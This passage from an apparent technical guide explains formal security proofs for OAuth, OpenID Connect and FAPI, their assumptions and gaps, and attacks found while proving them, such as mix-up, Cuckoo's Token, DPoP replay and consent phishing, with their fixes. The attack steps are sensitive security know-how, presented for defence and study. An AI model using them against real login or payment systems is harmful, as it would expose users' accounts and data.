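The issuer parameter alone wouldn't stop this attack, because the attacker's server writes the redirect and can put any identifier in it. In the mix-up attack, the honest server writes the redirect, so the identifier is true. The client can detect a false identifier only by comparing it with a record of the user's choice, so the fix is to store that choice in the session. Fett and colleagues call this "explicit user intention tracking". A client that does this without checking the issuer is vulnerable to the mix-up attack, so a client with several servers needs both.

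### The three properties

With the fixes in place, Fett and colleagues prove three properties.

**Authorization.** Take any point in any run, any authorization server, any honest client and any user. If the attacker can obtain the data that this client can access at this server for this user, then at least one of the following is corrupt:

- the authorization server
- the user's browser
- a client that the user trusts with their password

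The last item is there because, in one mode, the user types a password into the client. In the client credentials mode, the data belongs to no particular user, and the only exception is a corrupt authorization server.

**Authentication.** When a user logs in to a client through OAuth, the client gives the browser a "service token", which represents the logged-in session much like a session cookie. An attacker cannot obtain a service token that an honest client issued for a user, and so cannot log in as that user, unless the authorization server used for that login, the user's browser, or a client trusted with the user's password is corrupt.

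**Session integrity** means that a flow completes in an honest user's browser only if that user started a flow. If the authorization server in the completed flow is also honest, the flow must have completed for the same identity with which the user started it. This second guarantee requires an honest server because a malicious one can claim that any of its own accounts belongs to the user. Fett and colleagues prove one version of session integrity for access to data and another for login.

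The first two properties hold against a network attacker, but session integrity holds only against web attackers because of a general weakness of cookies that has little to do with OAuth. A network attacker can forge an unencrypted page from the client's domain and use it to overwrite the encrypted site's cookies. This lets the attacker replace the user's session with the attacker's own, whatever `state` value the client uses. Fett and colleagues note that more robust session mechanisms are conceivable, but no standard for them existed.

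The authorization property protects data available to an honest client. If a user reads the consent page and grants calendar access to a malicious assistant, the attacker gets the appointments. This doesn't violate the theorem, which doesn't cover what a dishonest client does with access the user gave it.

### How the proof works

The proof uses the same kind of argument as the small HTTPS example in the last section, but involves many more secrets. The argument for authorization in the code flow is easier to understand if we work backward from the data.

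The honest authorization server, which in this model also stores the data, releases it only in response to a request with a valid access token. HTTPS protects the response. So an attacker who wants the data has to get a token, and for that they need an authorization code, since the server sends tokens to honest clients only over encrypted connections. The central question is therefore whether the attacker can learn a code that an honest server issued for an honest client. The code passes through three places where it could leak:

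- **The redirect from the server.** The server sends the browser only to an HTTPS address on a domain that belongs to the client. The browser encrypts its request for that domain, so the attacker can't read it.
- **The page in the browser.** The client's page contains no attacker script that could read the address, and the referrer policy keeps the code out of requests to other sites.
- **The client's own request.** The client sends the code to the server in its session record, but only after checking that the issuer in the redirect matches. An honest server always gives its true identifier, so the code goes back to the server that issued it.

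Without the issuer check, the last of these arguments fails, and the run in which it fails is the mix-up attack. An attempted proof can thus uncover an attack that nobody was looking for. The 307 attack belongs to a different part of the proof, which shows that the attacker can't learn the user's password. Proving this requires checking every message that contains the password, including the request that the browser repeats after a 307 redirect.

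The authentication proof reuses much of this. To get a service token for the user's account, the attacker would have to give the client a code or token for that account, and the earlier steps show that the attacker can't obtain one.

Session integrity needs a different argument because the danger is a forged message rather than a leaked secret. The proof starts from a completed flow and works backward. The client completed the flow because it received a `state` value that matches the browser's session. Only the client, the browser and the chosen authorization server can know this value, so the session must have started with a request from the client's own page in that browser. This means the user started the flow. The session record and the issuer then connect the completed flow to the server and identity the user chose.

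### What the proof assumes

A real deployment can rely on the theorem only if it meets the assumptions of the model. The main ones are:

- **HTTPS.** Clients and authorization servers use it for their OAuth endpoints, the web addresses that take part in the flow.
- **No cross-site scripting at honest parties.** Cross-site scripting is a flaw that lets an attacker run a script inside someone else's web page. A script on the page that receives the redirect could read the code from the address.
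- **No open redirectors at honest parties.** An open redirector is a page that forwards the browser to any address given in the link. It could pass a code or token on to the attacker.
- **A fresh `state` value.** The client creates an unguessable value for each flow, ties it to the browser session and accepts it once.
- **A recorded choice of server.** The client stores in the session which authorization server the user selected.

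The model also includes the fixes for the other attacks: the 303 redirect, the issuer check and the referrer policy. Programmers have to implement all of these, and the theorem does not show how often they do. The state leak and naïve attacks worked against Facebook's own software kit and a major newspaper, so even well-funded developers were missing some of the fixes in 2016.

In the IETF's current advice, which builds on this work, Lodderstedt and colleagues define two attackers that match the web and network attackers of the 2016 analysis, and call this "a minimal attacker model". They add three more: one who can read the server's response to the browser, one who can read the browser's request to the server, and one who has obtained an access token. Real attacks had shown that all three occur, for example through phones on which two apps claim the same redirect address, or through compromised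 resource servers. The 2016 proof shows that codes and tokens don't leak under its assumptions, but it doesn't cover what happens if they leak anyway. Later proofs about the Financial-grade API address that question.

### How strictly the server must check the redirect URI

The theorem holds even though the model allows looser checks on redirect URIs than current advice does. An authorization server in the model may check only the URI's origin, meaning that it uses HTTPS and belongs to the client's domain. If the assistant registered `https://assistant.example/return`, the server may also accept `https://assistant.example/help`.

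By the test from the last section, this makes the result stronger. A server that demands an exact match accepts fewer addresses than the model allows, so the attacker has fewer options. The proof relies only on the domain and HTTPS, because these are enough to ensure that the browser delivers the code only to the honest client.

But this leniency depends on the other assumptions. Any page on the client's domain could receive a code, so every page has to be free of scripts, redirectors and external content that might pass it on. The clients in the model have only a few pages, all of which behave correctly, whereas a company's real website may have thousands, written by different teams. Lodderstedt and colleagues give an example from the implicit mode, in which a server accepts any parameters after the registered address and the page at that address is an open redirector. The attacker adds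 a parameter that points to their own website, and the browser carries the access token there. Exact matching would have blocked the request. So the 2016 theorem and the 2025 rule of exact matching don't seem to conflict, because the rule protects deployments in which some page on the client's domain breaks the theorem's assumptions.

The model's origin check requires an exact match on the full domain name, so the proof doesn't cover servers that accept patterns. Even if a server interprets `https://*.somesite.example/*` correctly, it accepts every subdomain, and an attacker may be able to take over one that the company has abandoned.

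The 2012 standard also requires a second check when the client exchanges the code. If the client included a redirect URI in its first request, it must send the same one again, and the server must compare the two. This can reveal that an attacker obtained the code through a manipulated redirect URI. Lodderstedt and colleagues report that providers "very often ignore" this requirement, perhaps because the standard doesn't make its purpose clear.

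### Scopes, expiry and revocation

The model omits some parts of OAuth. It has no scopes, so a client that gets access to a user's account can access all of that user's data. Its tokens never expire, and neither the user nor the server can revoke them.

For the three properties above, these omissions mostly make the attacker stronger. A stolen token in the model would give access to everything and never expire, yet the proof shows that the attacker doesn't get one. Real tokens that are narrower and expire would give a thief less access. Adding scopes and expiry is unlikely to break the secrecy argument, although Fett and colleagues don't prove that it holds with scopes.

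The omissions matter much more for claims about what the rightful client can do. Suppose a vendor says that its assistant can read the user's calendar but can't delete anything, because it only has a read-only token and OAuth has been formally verified. The formal verification doesn't support this claim. The model can't express the difference between reading and deleting, so no theorem about the model can state that a read-only token prevents deletion. All three properties could still hold if a resource server ignored scopes and let every token authorize every action.

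The claim may still be true, depending on whether the authorization server attaches the right scopes, the consent page describes them correctly, and the resource server checks them on every request. The 2016 proof covers none of these conditions, which need testing and code review at the particular service.

The same goes for time limits. A user who disconnects an assistant expects it to lose access, perhaps within the hour, when its last token expires. That expectation is also a security property, but to prove it, someone would first have to define it in a model that includes revocation and time.

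Another gap is that the model treats the authorization server and the resource server as one party, so the server that issues a token also accepts it. The model therefore doesn't represent a deployment in which several independent resource servers, one of them malicious, accept tokens from one authorization server. On a plain reading, the theorem can't show whether audience restriction works.

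## The OpenID Connect proof: server discovery and automatic client registration

In the 2016 OAuth model, every client starts with correct settings for each authorization server it uses, and those settings never change. OpenID Connect has two extensions, discovery and dynamic client registration, that let a client obtain its settings automatically from a server it has not used before. *The Web SSO Standard OpenID Connect* (Fett, Küsters and Schmitz, 2017) gave the first security proof for OpenID Connect, which covers both extensions.

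According to *Automated Repair of OpenID Connect Programs (Extended Version)* (2025), OpenID Connect is the most popular protocol for single sign-on (logging in to many sites with one account). Designers of agent systems also reuse its extensions for server discovery and automatic client registration. For example, the proposal *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) adds fields to both, such as the agent's provider and capabilities.

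Fett and colleagues had to write a new proof rather than extend their OAuth proof, because these extensions let a client change the data that a server stores about it and let a malicious server supply settings that a client relies on. The new proof covers all three modes of OpenID Connect. In the authorization code mode, the client fetches the ID token directly from the authorization server. In the implicit mode, the ID token arrives through the browser. In the hybrid mode, the browser delivers a code along with an ID token, an access token or both, and the client exchanges the code for more tokens. A client in the model can pick a different mode for each login.

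### How a client meets an unknown server

Suppose a user wants to log in to the calendar assistant with the address `ana@mail.example`, and the assistant has never dealt with that domain.

1. **Find the issuer.** The assistant asks the server at mail.example which authorization server is responsible for this address. It uses WebFinger, a protocol for looking up information about an address. The answer contains an issuer identifier, which is an HTTPS address.
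2. **Fetch the configuration.** The assistant downloads a document from the issuer. It lists the addresses for logging in, exchanging codes, registering clients and downloading the server's public key.
3. **Fetch the key.** The assistant downloads the public key, which it needs to verify ID tokens.
4. **Register.** The assistant sends its redirect URIs to the registration address. The server returns a client identifier and, optionally, a secret.

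The login then continues in one of the three modes. Nobody at either company has to approve anything.

### What a malicious server can do

An attacker can run a server that answers all these requests with whatever the attacker chooses. This allows the mix-up attack from the last section that needs no tampering. The malicious server's configuration lists the honest server's login page but its own address for exchanging codes. Automatic registration helps the attacker because the malicious server can give the client the same identifier that the client already has at the honest server. The honest server then recognizes the client in the login request and sends the browser back to the right redirect URI.

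In the hybrid mode, the malicious server can also answer the code exchange with a made-up access token. The client then has two access tokens, because the honest server has already sent a real one through the browser. When the client asks the malicious server for the user's data, it may attach the real token, as the Apache module mod_auth_openidc did. Fett and colleagues show that the issuer check on the redirect prevents all these variants. In his thesis, Fett lists the mix-up attack as not applicable to the implicit mode, presumably because the ID token arrives with the response and identifies the honest server.

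A malicious discovery service can also give the client addresses on the client's own internal network. In this attack, called server-side request forgery, the attacker gets a server to send requests to machines that the attacker can't reach directly. Mainka and colleagues had already described it for clients. Fett and colleagues point out that authorization servers are vulnerable too, even without discovery. A login request may contain a `request_uri` parameter, an address from which the server fetches the remaining parameters, and an attacker can put any address there. Clients and authorization servers both need to filter the requests they send.

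Their other addition concerns "third-party login initiation", an optional feature that lets any website start a login at the client by sending the browser to a special address and naming an authorization server. Members of the OpenID Foundation confirmed that this is essentially a deliberate bypass of the client's protection against forged requests. Fett and colleagues recommend leaving the feature out or asking the user for explicit confirmation.

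### The guidelines

All four attacks from the 2016 analysis also work against OpenID Connect, so the guidelines repeat those fixes. They also include the following:

- The client checks the `Origin` header on the request that starts a login, and the authorization server checks it on the request that submits the password. The proof shows that no other address needs this check, as long as `state` protects the redirect.
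- The client creates a new `state` value for every login attempt. Otherwise a malicious server could learn the value in one login and use it to force another.
- After a login, the client replaces the session identifier, in case an attacker planted the old one in the browser.
- Both parties keep their OpenID Connect pages on separate domains from more vulnerable pages, and load no outside scripts there.
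- Both parties treat incoming data as untrusted, including the user details that an authorization server supplies. A malicious server could put a script in a user's name, and a careless client would run it.

The model follows these guidelines, so they are premises of the theorem. Fett and colleagues admit that real websites can't always follow them, because many operators want advertising or tracking scripts on the same origin.

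### Discovery and registration in the model

The client in the model stores an issuer for each email address. For each issuer, it stores a configuration, a public key and its own credentials. If a login needs a missing entry, the client requests it over HTTPS and continues when the response arrives. The proof establishes one result for each step, provided that both the client and the authorization server are honest.

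| Step | What the client does | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Find the issuer | Asks the domain in the email address, and checks that the answer is about that address | The issuer identifier is one of the server's own domains |
| Fetch the configuration | Asks the issuer, and checks that the document names the same issuer | Every address in it belongs to the server and uses HTTPS |
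| Fetch the key | Asks the address in the configuration | The key is the server's own |
| Register | Sends only its own HTTPS redirect URIs | The server ties the client's identifier to these URIs only |

The results build on one another, starting with the domain in the email address. HTTPS protects the client's first request to that domain. The client gets the right issuer from the response, uses the issuer to find the right configuration, and uses the configuration to find the right key. Discovery therefore ties the settings to the domain the user entered, but it gives no reason to trust whoever runs that domain.

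These results do not apply to malicious servers. In the algorithms, the client does not appear to check that the addresses in a configuration share a domain, so it would accept the mixed configuration described above. The theorem still holds because of the issuer check on the redirect.

The authorization server in the model accepts registrations from anyone and stores whatever redirect URIs it receives. The attacker chooses the identifiers of honest clients, provided the server hasn't already assigned them. Real servers choose identifiers themselves, so this makes the modeled attacker stronger, and the proof doesn't depend on identifiers being secret or hard to guess. The server decides arbitrarily whether to issue a client secret, so the theorem covers clients without one. The algorithms don't include PKCE.

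### The ID token checks

In the model, an ID token is a signed term:

`sig([iss: d, sub: u, aud: c, nonce: n], k)`

Here d is the issuer, u the user's identifier, c the identifier of the client that the token is meant for, n the nonce from the login request, and k the server's private signing key. The client checks the following:

- **Issuer and signature.** The token must name the issuer that the client expects for this login, and the signature must match the key from discovery. The client then records the user as the pair ⟨d, u⟩. A malicious server can put any user identifier in a token, but the client will file it under that server's own issuer.
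- **Audience.** The token must contain the client's own identifier at that issuer. A malicious client receives valid ID tokens from everyone who logs in to it. Without the audience check, its operator could present one of these tokens to an honest client and log in as that user.
- **Nonce.** If the client sent a nonce, the token must contain the same one.

Authentication depends on the issuer, signature and audience checks. The proof shows that the attacker can't learn an ID token that an honest server issued for an honest client and a user with an honest browser. The attacker may well have tokens issued for other clients, and the audience check makes the client reject them.

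No step of the written proof appears to use the nonce check, and the modeled client sends a nonce only in the implicit mode. The session integrity proof relies on `state` instead. Fett and colleagues say the nonce can prevent some replay attacks if a client doesn't use `state` or if the `state` value leaks, but the theorem assumes that neither happens.

### The theorem

The theorem allows as many parties, and as much corruption, as the OAuth theorem. It establishes four properties:

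- **Authentication.** An attacker can't obtain the session identifier that an honest client creates when a user logs in, if the user's browser and the authorization server responsible for the user's address are honest.
- **Authorization.** An attacker can't obtain an access token that an honest authorization server created for a user with an honest browser and an honest client registered there.
- **Session integrity for authentication and for authorization.** As with OAuth, an honest client logs an honest browser in, or uses an access token in a session with it, only if the user started that session. If the authorization server is honest, the user also logged in there with the same identity.

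The first two again hold against a network attacker, and session integrity only against web attackers.

The authentication proof resembles the one for OAuth but uses ID tokens. The client sends the session identifier only to whoever supplied a valid ID token or a code that the client could exchange for one, and the attacker cannot have either.

The first two properties require the user's own authorization server to be honest, but not the other servers that the client uses. A client that follows the guidelines can therefore discover and register with any number of malicious servers without putting users' accounts at honest servers at risk. This is probably the most useful part of the theorem for a client that connects to unfamiliar servers.

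The session integrity guarantee is weaker when a malicious server is involved. During discovery, that server can name another server as responsible for the user's address. The client may then interact with a server the user never meant to use, and the theorem guarantees only that the user started a login.

### What the proof leaves out

The model has no **scopes**. Its login request contains the mode, the redirect URI, the client identifier, `state` and sometimes a nonce, but omits the `openid` scope that the real protocol uses. As in the 2016 model, the proof can't show that a token permits one action and not another.

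Fett and colleagues don't model consent as a separate step. They count a user who fills out the login form as having consented to the login at the client. The server's record of a client contains its identifier, its redirect URIs and possibly a secret, but no name to show the user. The proof therefore doesn't establish that users know which client they are approving. This matters more when registration is automatic, because an attacker can register a client as easily as anyone else, and the theorem, like the one for OAuth, doesn't protect users who give a malicious client access.

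As in the 2016 model, the client doesn't check the expiry date in an ID token, because the web model doesn't represent time. The client also appears never to refresh a stored entry, and each server appears to keep one signing key for the whole run. The theorem doesn't cover a server that replaces its key or moves to a new domain.

The model by Fett and colleagues also leaves out changing or deleting a registration, logout, details about the user beyond an identifier, and ratings of how reliably a server checked the user's identity. *Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID FAPI 2.0 Security Profile*, a later paper by Hosseyni, Küsters and Würtele, covers a stricter family of protocols that includes an extension for managing registrations.

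The last gap is that the client in the model finds an authorization server from a user's email address. It then sends access tokens to the same host that exchanges codes, and the model has no independent resource servers. A client that starts from a resource server's address has to learn which authorization server issues tokens for that server, and a malicious resource server could give a false answer. On a plain reading, the 2017 theorem doesn't cover that step.

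## The Financial-grade API: proofs for the case where tokens leak

The OAuth and OpenID Connect proofs don't cover what happens after a token leaks, for example through server logs or phishing. The OpenID Foundation designed the Financial-grade API (FAPI) to protect users even then. FAPI is a profile of OAuth, a fixed selection of OAuth's options and extensions, and despite its name it doesn't define an API. The foundation wrote it for banks. Budgeting and payment companies used to ask customers for their banking passwords and log in on their behalf, until laws such as the EU's payment services directive made banks offer interfaces for this access.

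*An Extensive Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID Financial-grade API* (Fett, Hosseyni and Küsters, 2019) examines the first version, FAPI 1.0. *Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID FAPI 2.0* (Hosseyni, Küsters and Würtele, 2024) examines its completely redesigned successor, which is also meant for health records and government services. Both teams used the Web Infrastructure Model and worked while the OpenID Foundation was still writing the standards. Each team found attacks while trying to prove the draft secure, then proved a corrected version secure.

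### Binding a token to a certificate

FAPI 1.0 has a read-only mode and a stricter read-write mode for actions such as payments. Only the read-write mode binds tokens to a key, whereas FAPI 2.0 binds every token. One of the two methods FAPI 2.0 allows is mutual TLS, in which the client has to present a certificate as well as the server, rather than the server alone as in ordinary HTTPS.

1. The client connects to the authorization server to exchange its code. While setting up the connection, it presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
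2. The authorization server creates the access token and records a hash of the certificate with it. If the token is a signed document, the hash can go inside. If the token is a random string, the authorization server keeps the hash and the resource server asks for it later, a procedure called token introspection.
3. The client connects to the resource server with the same certificate, proves again that it holds the key, and sends the token.
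4. The resource server checks that the token is valid and that the recorded hash matches the certificate on this connection.

A thief may well have a copy of the certificate, which isn't secret. But the thief can't set up the connection in step 3 without the private key, so the stolen token is useless to them.

### DPoP

DPoP, the other method, puts the proof in the request instead of the connection. The client generates a key pair, and for every request it signs a small document, the DPoP proof, and attaches it as a header. The authorization server binds the new token to the public key in the proof that came with the code. From then on, each request to the resource server carries the token and a fresh proof with these fields:

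| Field | Content | What the resource server checks |
|---|---|---|
| `jwk` | The client's public key | It verifies the signature, and the token is bound to this key |
| `htm`, `htu` | The request's method and web address, without parameters | Both match the request that arrived |
| `ath` | A hash of the access token | It matches the token in the request |
| `iat` | The time of signing | It is recent |
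| `jti` | A unique identifier | Optionally, that no earlier proof had it |
| `nonce` | A value the server handed out earlier, if it uses this option | It matches |

A thief who has only the token can't sign a proof. One who has also copied an old proof can use it only with the same token, method and address, and only while it counts as recent. But the signature doesn't cover the body of the request, so a copied proof can still be abused. *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile* (Fett, Tonge and Heenan, 2025), the final standard, gives the example of an attacker resending a payment request with a different amount or destination account.

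In the DPoP standard, Fett and colleagues also describe a malicious resource server that takes the tokens it receives and tries them at other servers. Audience restriction would stop this, but they report that many deployments have found it too cumbersome, and they consider key binding the more robust defense. The DPoP proofs that the malicious server has received don't work elsewhere, because they name its own address.

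If an attacker gets a script to run inside a browser-based client, the script can use the client's key to sign proofs, even when the browser never reveals the key. Fett and colleagues see "most likely no feasible defense" at this level and declare the problem out of scope.

FAPI 1.0 offered an extension called OAuth Token Binding, which filled the role DPoP now has in FAPI 2.0. With Token Binding, a browser or client keeps a separate key pair for each website and signs a value unique to each connection. Few products ever supported it, but it matters for the 2019 theorem.

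### A stronger attacker

The attacker in both analyses controls the network, as in the OAuth proof, but also has powers that would immediately break plain OAuth. The FAPI working group based most of these powers on incidents it considered realistic. For example, a login request can end up in a browser history or in the files of antivirus software that inspects encrypted traffic. On a phone, two apps can claim the same redirect address. Someone can also persuade a developer to enter a false address for exchanging codes.

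| Attacker's power | FAPI 1.0 analysis | FAPI 2.0, first draft | FAPI 2.0, after the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request that takes the browser to the login page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the redirect that returns the code | For apps on the user's device | Yes | No |
| Make the client send its code to the attacker's server | In read-write mode | For clients that don't download the server's settings | No, because clients must download them |
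| Obtain the access token | In read-write mode | Yes, with the rest of the request to the resource server | Yes, but only after the resource server has processed the request |
| Read or alter the resource server's response | No | Yes | No |

The assumption in the last row was a mistake in the draft. An attacker who can read the resource server's response already has the user's data, so no protocol could keep it secret. Hosseyni and colleagues pointed this out, and the working group dropped the assumption. *FAPI 2.0 Attacker Model* (Fett, 2025) records these changes and also lists what the profile leaves out, including compromised browsers, programming errors and private keys disclosed by human error.

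### A bound token that still gets misused

Both teams found the Cuckoo's Token attack. Suppose a budgeting assistant lets customers choose among several authorization servers, and an attacker controls one of them. The attacker has also obtained a victim's access token for an honest bank, but can't use it directly because it is bound to the assistant's key.

1. The attacker opens an account with the assistant as an ordinary customer and chooses the malicious authorization server.
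2. The malicious server skips the login and returns a made-up code with its own issuer identifier. The assistant's issuer check succeeds, because this really is the server that the customer chose.
3. The assistant sends the code to the malicious server, which answers with the victim's stolen token.
4. The assistant can't tell that anything is wrong, because clients must treat access tokens as strings without meaning. It sends the token to the bank's resource server and proves that it holds the key.
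5. The resource server finds a valid token and a correct proof, so it returns the victim's transactions.
6. The assistant shows them to the attacker, in whose session it received the token.

In this attack the binding worked as designed. Only the assistant used the token, and the bank could verify that. But the binding doesn't cover which user the assistant is serving when it uses the token. The attack therefore disproves the FAPI 1.0 draft's claim that with binding, "the phished access tokens cannot be used". Fett and colleagues conclude that any system with bound tokens must also prevent the rightful holder from using a leaked token involuntarily.

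The attack works only if the assistant would send a token it received from the malicious authorization server to the honest bank's resource server. Fett and colleagues consider this plausible where clients obtain their settings automatically, or where someone can trick a developer into entering a particular address.

They propose that the client tell the resource server which authorization server gave it the token. In the example, the assistant would name the malicious server, and the resource server would detect that the honest one had issued the token and reject it. Five years later, Hosseyni and colleagues found the attack again in FAPI 2.0 and proposed the same fix. The working group described the fix in the standard but left it optional, reasoning that the attack needs a powerful attacker and that the conditions for it don't exist in many ecosystems. There was also no standard way for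 a client to send the issuer's name.

The final profile lists two alternatives. A client can use a different key for each authorization server. The assistant in step 4 would then sign with the key it reserves for the malicious server, and the bank would reject the proof. Short token lifetimes also help, though they only reduce the time available for the attack.

### The other attacks on FAPI 1.0

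Access Token Injection with ID Token Replay has the same result but needs no malicious authorization server. The attacker logs in at the honest server with their own account and receives a genuine ID token through the browser. The client has a false address for exchanging codes, so it contacts the attacker, who returns the victim's access token and a copy of the same ID token. The client checks that both ID tokens name the same user and issuer, and the check passes because the tokens are identical. The fix is to require the second ID token to include a hash of the access token, because the attacker can't forge the honest server's signature on such a token.

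The PKCE Chosen Challenge attack affects public clients in read-only mode. A malicious app on the user's phone starts the flow with the honest app's identifier and a challenge for which it has the verifier. The authorization code goes to the honest app's redirect address and leaks from there, and the malicious app redeems it. Fett and colleagues propose that the client sign its request so the authorization server can verify which client sent the challenge. This requires public clients to store a signing key securely, although by definition they are assumed to be unable to do so.

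The Authorization Request Leak attack breaks session integrity. An attacker who reads the login request learns its `state` value, logs in with their own account, and gets the victim's browser to deliver the resulting code to the client. The `state` check succeeds, and the victim may then upload personal documents to the attacker's account. Fett and colleagues found no fix that avoids major changes to the protocol. Only web-server clients that use OAuth Token Binding resist the attack, because with these clients the user's browser must prove that it holds its own key.

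The theorem shows that, with the fixes in place, FAPI 1.0 guarantees authorization and authentication in all its configurations, but session integrity only for web server clients with OAuth Token Binding. This session integrity result is stronger than the earlier ones for OAuth and OpenID Connect because it also holds against network attackers. A newer type of cookie that unencrypted pages can't overwrite made this possible.

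### What the second analysis found

FAPI 2.0 has far fewer options. All clients are confidential, use PKCE, and check the issuer. The client now sends its request parameters directly to the authorization server in a "pushed authorization request" instead of passing them through the browser. It authenticates itself and receives a reference, which the browser carries to the login page.

Two of the attacks start from a false address for exchanging codes. In Attacker Token Injection, the client receives a token for the attacker's own account, bound to the client's key, and uses it in the victim's session. This breaks session integrity. Client Impersonation is more serious because it gives the attacker a working token for the victim's data. It targets clients that authenticate with a signed statement naming themselves and the authorization server. (Audience injection, which researchers published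 in 2025, exploits the part of such statements that names the recipient.)

The attacker collects two unused statements at the false address. When a victim later starts a flow with the attacker's authorization server, the attacker uses one statement to push a request to the honest server in the client's name, but with the attacker's redirect URI and PKCE challenge. The victim arrives at the honest server's login page, perhaps after a message about a partnership between the two providers, and approves the client they meant to approve. The authorization code goes to the attacker, who redeems it with the second statement and a DPoP proof signed with the attacker's key.

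The honest server has now bound a token for the victim's account to the attacker's key. Binding seems to give no protection here, because it ties a token to whichever key comes with the code and relies on client authentication to ensure that the key is the client's. The working group prevented both attacks by requiring clients to download the authorization server's settings, including the address for exchanging codes, directly from that server.

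In the DPoP Proof Replay attack, a request to the resource server leaks, giving the attacker both the token and a valid proof. None of the specifications required proofs to be single-use, so the attacker could send the request again. In a second version, the attacker blocks the client's request and sends the copy first, so a rule against repeated proofs doesn't help. The working group explained that it had leaked log files in mind, and changed the assumption so that requests leak only after the resource server has processed them. This rules out the second version. For the first, Hosseyni and colleagues proposed that the resource server issue a value for each proof and accept each value only once. Mutual TLS isn't vulnerable to either version because the attacker can't open a connection with the client's certificate.

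In the Browser Swapping attack, the attacker starts a flow with an honest client and sends the login link to a victim, who logs in and approves. If the attacker can read the redirect that returns the code, they deliver the code to the client in their own browser, and the client shows the attacker the victim's data. PKCE doesn't help, because the code belongs to the flow that the attacker started. Hosseyni and colleagues and the working group agreed that existing technology can't prevent this attack, so FAPI 2.0 no longer guarantees security when this redirect leaks.

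The Authorization Request Leak attack also works against FAPI 2.0, which dropped the one mechanism that had stopped it. The working group kept the assumption that authorization requests leak and documented some partial defenses. Hosseyni and colleagues limited their session integrity properties to flows in which the request doesn't leak.

"An Extensive Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID Financial-grade API" notes that members of the working group already knew the patterns behind Cuckoo's Token, Browser Swapping and Authorization Request Leak, and had tried to avoid them. This is fairly good evidence that attempting a proof finds flaws that expert review misses, at least in protocols of this size.

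*Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID FAPI 2.0 Family of Protocols*, by Hosseyni, Küsters and Würtele, reports a second round of analysis, which the Australian government helped fund and which added related protocols. One of these, FAPI-CIBA, lets a user start something on one device, such as a payment terminal, and approve it on their phone. Both devices show a short message so that the user can check that they are handling the same request. In the Cross-Device Consent Phishing attack, a malicious terminal poses as a customer of an honest client, receives the client's message and shows it to the user. The messages match, so the user approves, and the honest client logs the attacker in as the user. The attack works even though the access token is properly bound to the honest client's key throughout.

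### What is proved about a bound token

The 2024 theorem starts from a definition of a bound token. A token t is bound to a key k, an authorization server and a user identity id if the server's records contain an entry `rec` with:

`rec[access_token] ≡ t`, `rec[subject] ≡ id`, and `rec[cnf] ≡ [jkt: hash(k)]`

This is the version for DPoP, and for mutual TLS the last field has a different name. Here k is the public key.

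Now suppose that an honest resource server releases a piece of data r belonging to the identity id. Suppose also that the user's browser is honest, and so is the authorization server that manages access to r. Hosseyni and colleagues prove three things:

- The resource server released r in response to a request that contained an access token t.
- The token t is bound to some key k, to that authorization server and to id.
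- If k belongs to an honest client, the attacker can't derive r.

The browser, the resource server and the client must stay honest until the end of the run, and the authorization server at least until the release. Any other party may be malicious, including other clients, other authorization servers that the client uses, and other resource servers. The OAuth model couldn't represent that last group.

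Only a holder of the key can use a bound token. If that holder is an honest client, the data doesn't reach the attacker through the client either, which rules out the Cuckoo's Token attack. The third statement doesn't apply if the key belongs to a malicious app that the user approved or to a client that the attacker has taken over. It is unclear whether an agent steered by injected text still counts as an honest client.

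The proof of the third statement first shows that the request must have come from the client, since nobody else can produce a valid proof for the client's key before the resource server has received one. It then shows that the client doesn't give the data to the attacker. If it did, the attacker would have to have delivered the authorization code to the client, as in Browser Swapping. The client sends this code to the authorization server that manages the data and receives a token for id in return, so the code must belong to id. But another part of the proof shows that the attacker can't know such a code.

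Both halves rely on fixes that the standard leaves optional. The first needs one-time values in DPoP proofs. The second needs protection against the Cuckoo's Token attack, so the modeled client checks that the data it is requesting belongs to the authorization server that supplied the token. Hosseyni and colleagues write that their results apply only to implementations with these fixes.

The final profile is worded less carefully. It describes itself as "proved by formal analysis to meet the stated attacker model", yet says that many ecosystems may not need the protections against replay and stolen-token injection. A bank that uses DPoP and accepts the same proof twice can comply with the profile without being covered by the theorem. The alternatives it suggests also differ from what the team modeled. For instance, short-lived values reduce the time available for a replay but don't prevent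 it.

### Scopes and detailed authorization requests

The theorem doesn't show that a token permits only the actions the user approved. The definition of a bound token includes a key, a server and an identity, but no scope. The modeled client sends a scope value, but apparently only to indicate whether it is requesting an ID token. The modeled resource server checks who issued the token, which user it belongs to and which key it is bound to. So on a plain reading, any valid token for a user gives access to all of that user's data under the same authorization server.

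Hosseyni and colleagues explicitly leave out Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that lets a client ask for something as specific as one payment of a certain amount. FAPI 2.0 doesn't require the extension, and each authorization server decides what such a request means, so they saw no general way to model it. They also leave out refresh tokens and instead let access tokens last forever.

The 2019 model comes slightly closer because it has separate secrets for read and write access, and the authorization server records which mode the client used. But the authorization property requires only that the attacker obtain neither kind of secret. It doesn't rule out an honest client writing with a read-only token.

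The final profile requires resource servers to check that a token's authorization is sufficient for each request. Under the profile, clients should ask for only the access they need, and authorization servers should grant no more than that. Where scopes are too coarse, the profile recommends Rich Authorization Requests. These rules are reasonable, but the proofs give no evidence about how well they work.

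### The profile's status

The FAPI 2.0 Security Profile and its attacker model became final in February 2025. In July 2025, the OpenID Foundation's *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile and FAPI 2.0 Message Signing* (2025) announced conformance tests and certification for clients and authorization servers. Message Signing is a companion standard that lets a bank prove later that a client sent a particular payment order. It was then up for a vote, and the Foundation expected to publish it that August. Early adopters of FAPI 2.0 include HelseID, Norway's national login service for health care, and Australia's rules for sharing consumer data.

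FAPI 2.0 excludes public clients because the working group knows of no way to make them equally secure. This rules out a desktop assistant that ships with the same secret in every copy. An assistant that runs on its vendor's server can qualify, and so can one on the user's machine if each installation has its own protected key registered with the authorization server.

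## Attacks found in 2025 on clients that use many authorization servers

All the proofs so far allow a client to use honest and malicious authorization servers at the same time. In practice this seemed unlikely, because a website with a few well-known login providers rarely adds one that an attacker controls. In 2025, two research groups published attacks that depend on this situation. One found a flaw in how clients authenticate that the earlier proofs hadn't revealed, and the other found practical mix-up attacks on platforms where anyone can add an app.

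### Audience injection

A confidential client can authenticate by signing a statement with its private key instead of using a shared secret. The statement contains the client's identifier and an audience, which names the server the client is addressing. Servers need only the public key to verify the signature, so the client can use one key pair with all of them. The audience then prevents a statement made for one server from working at another.

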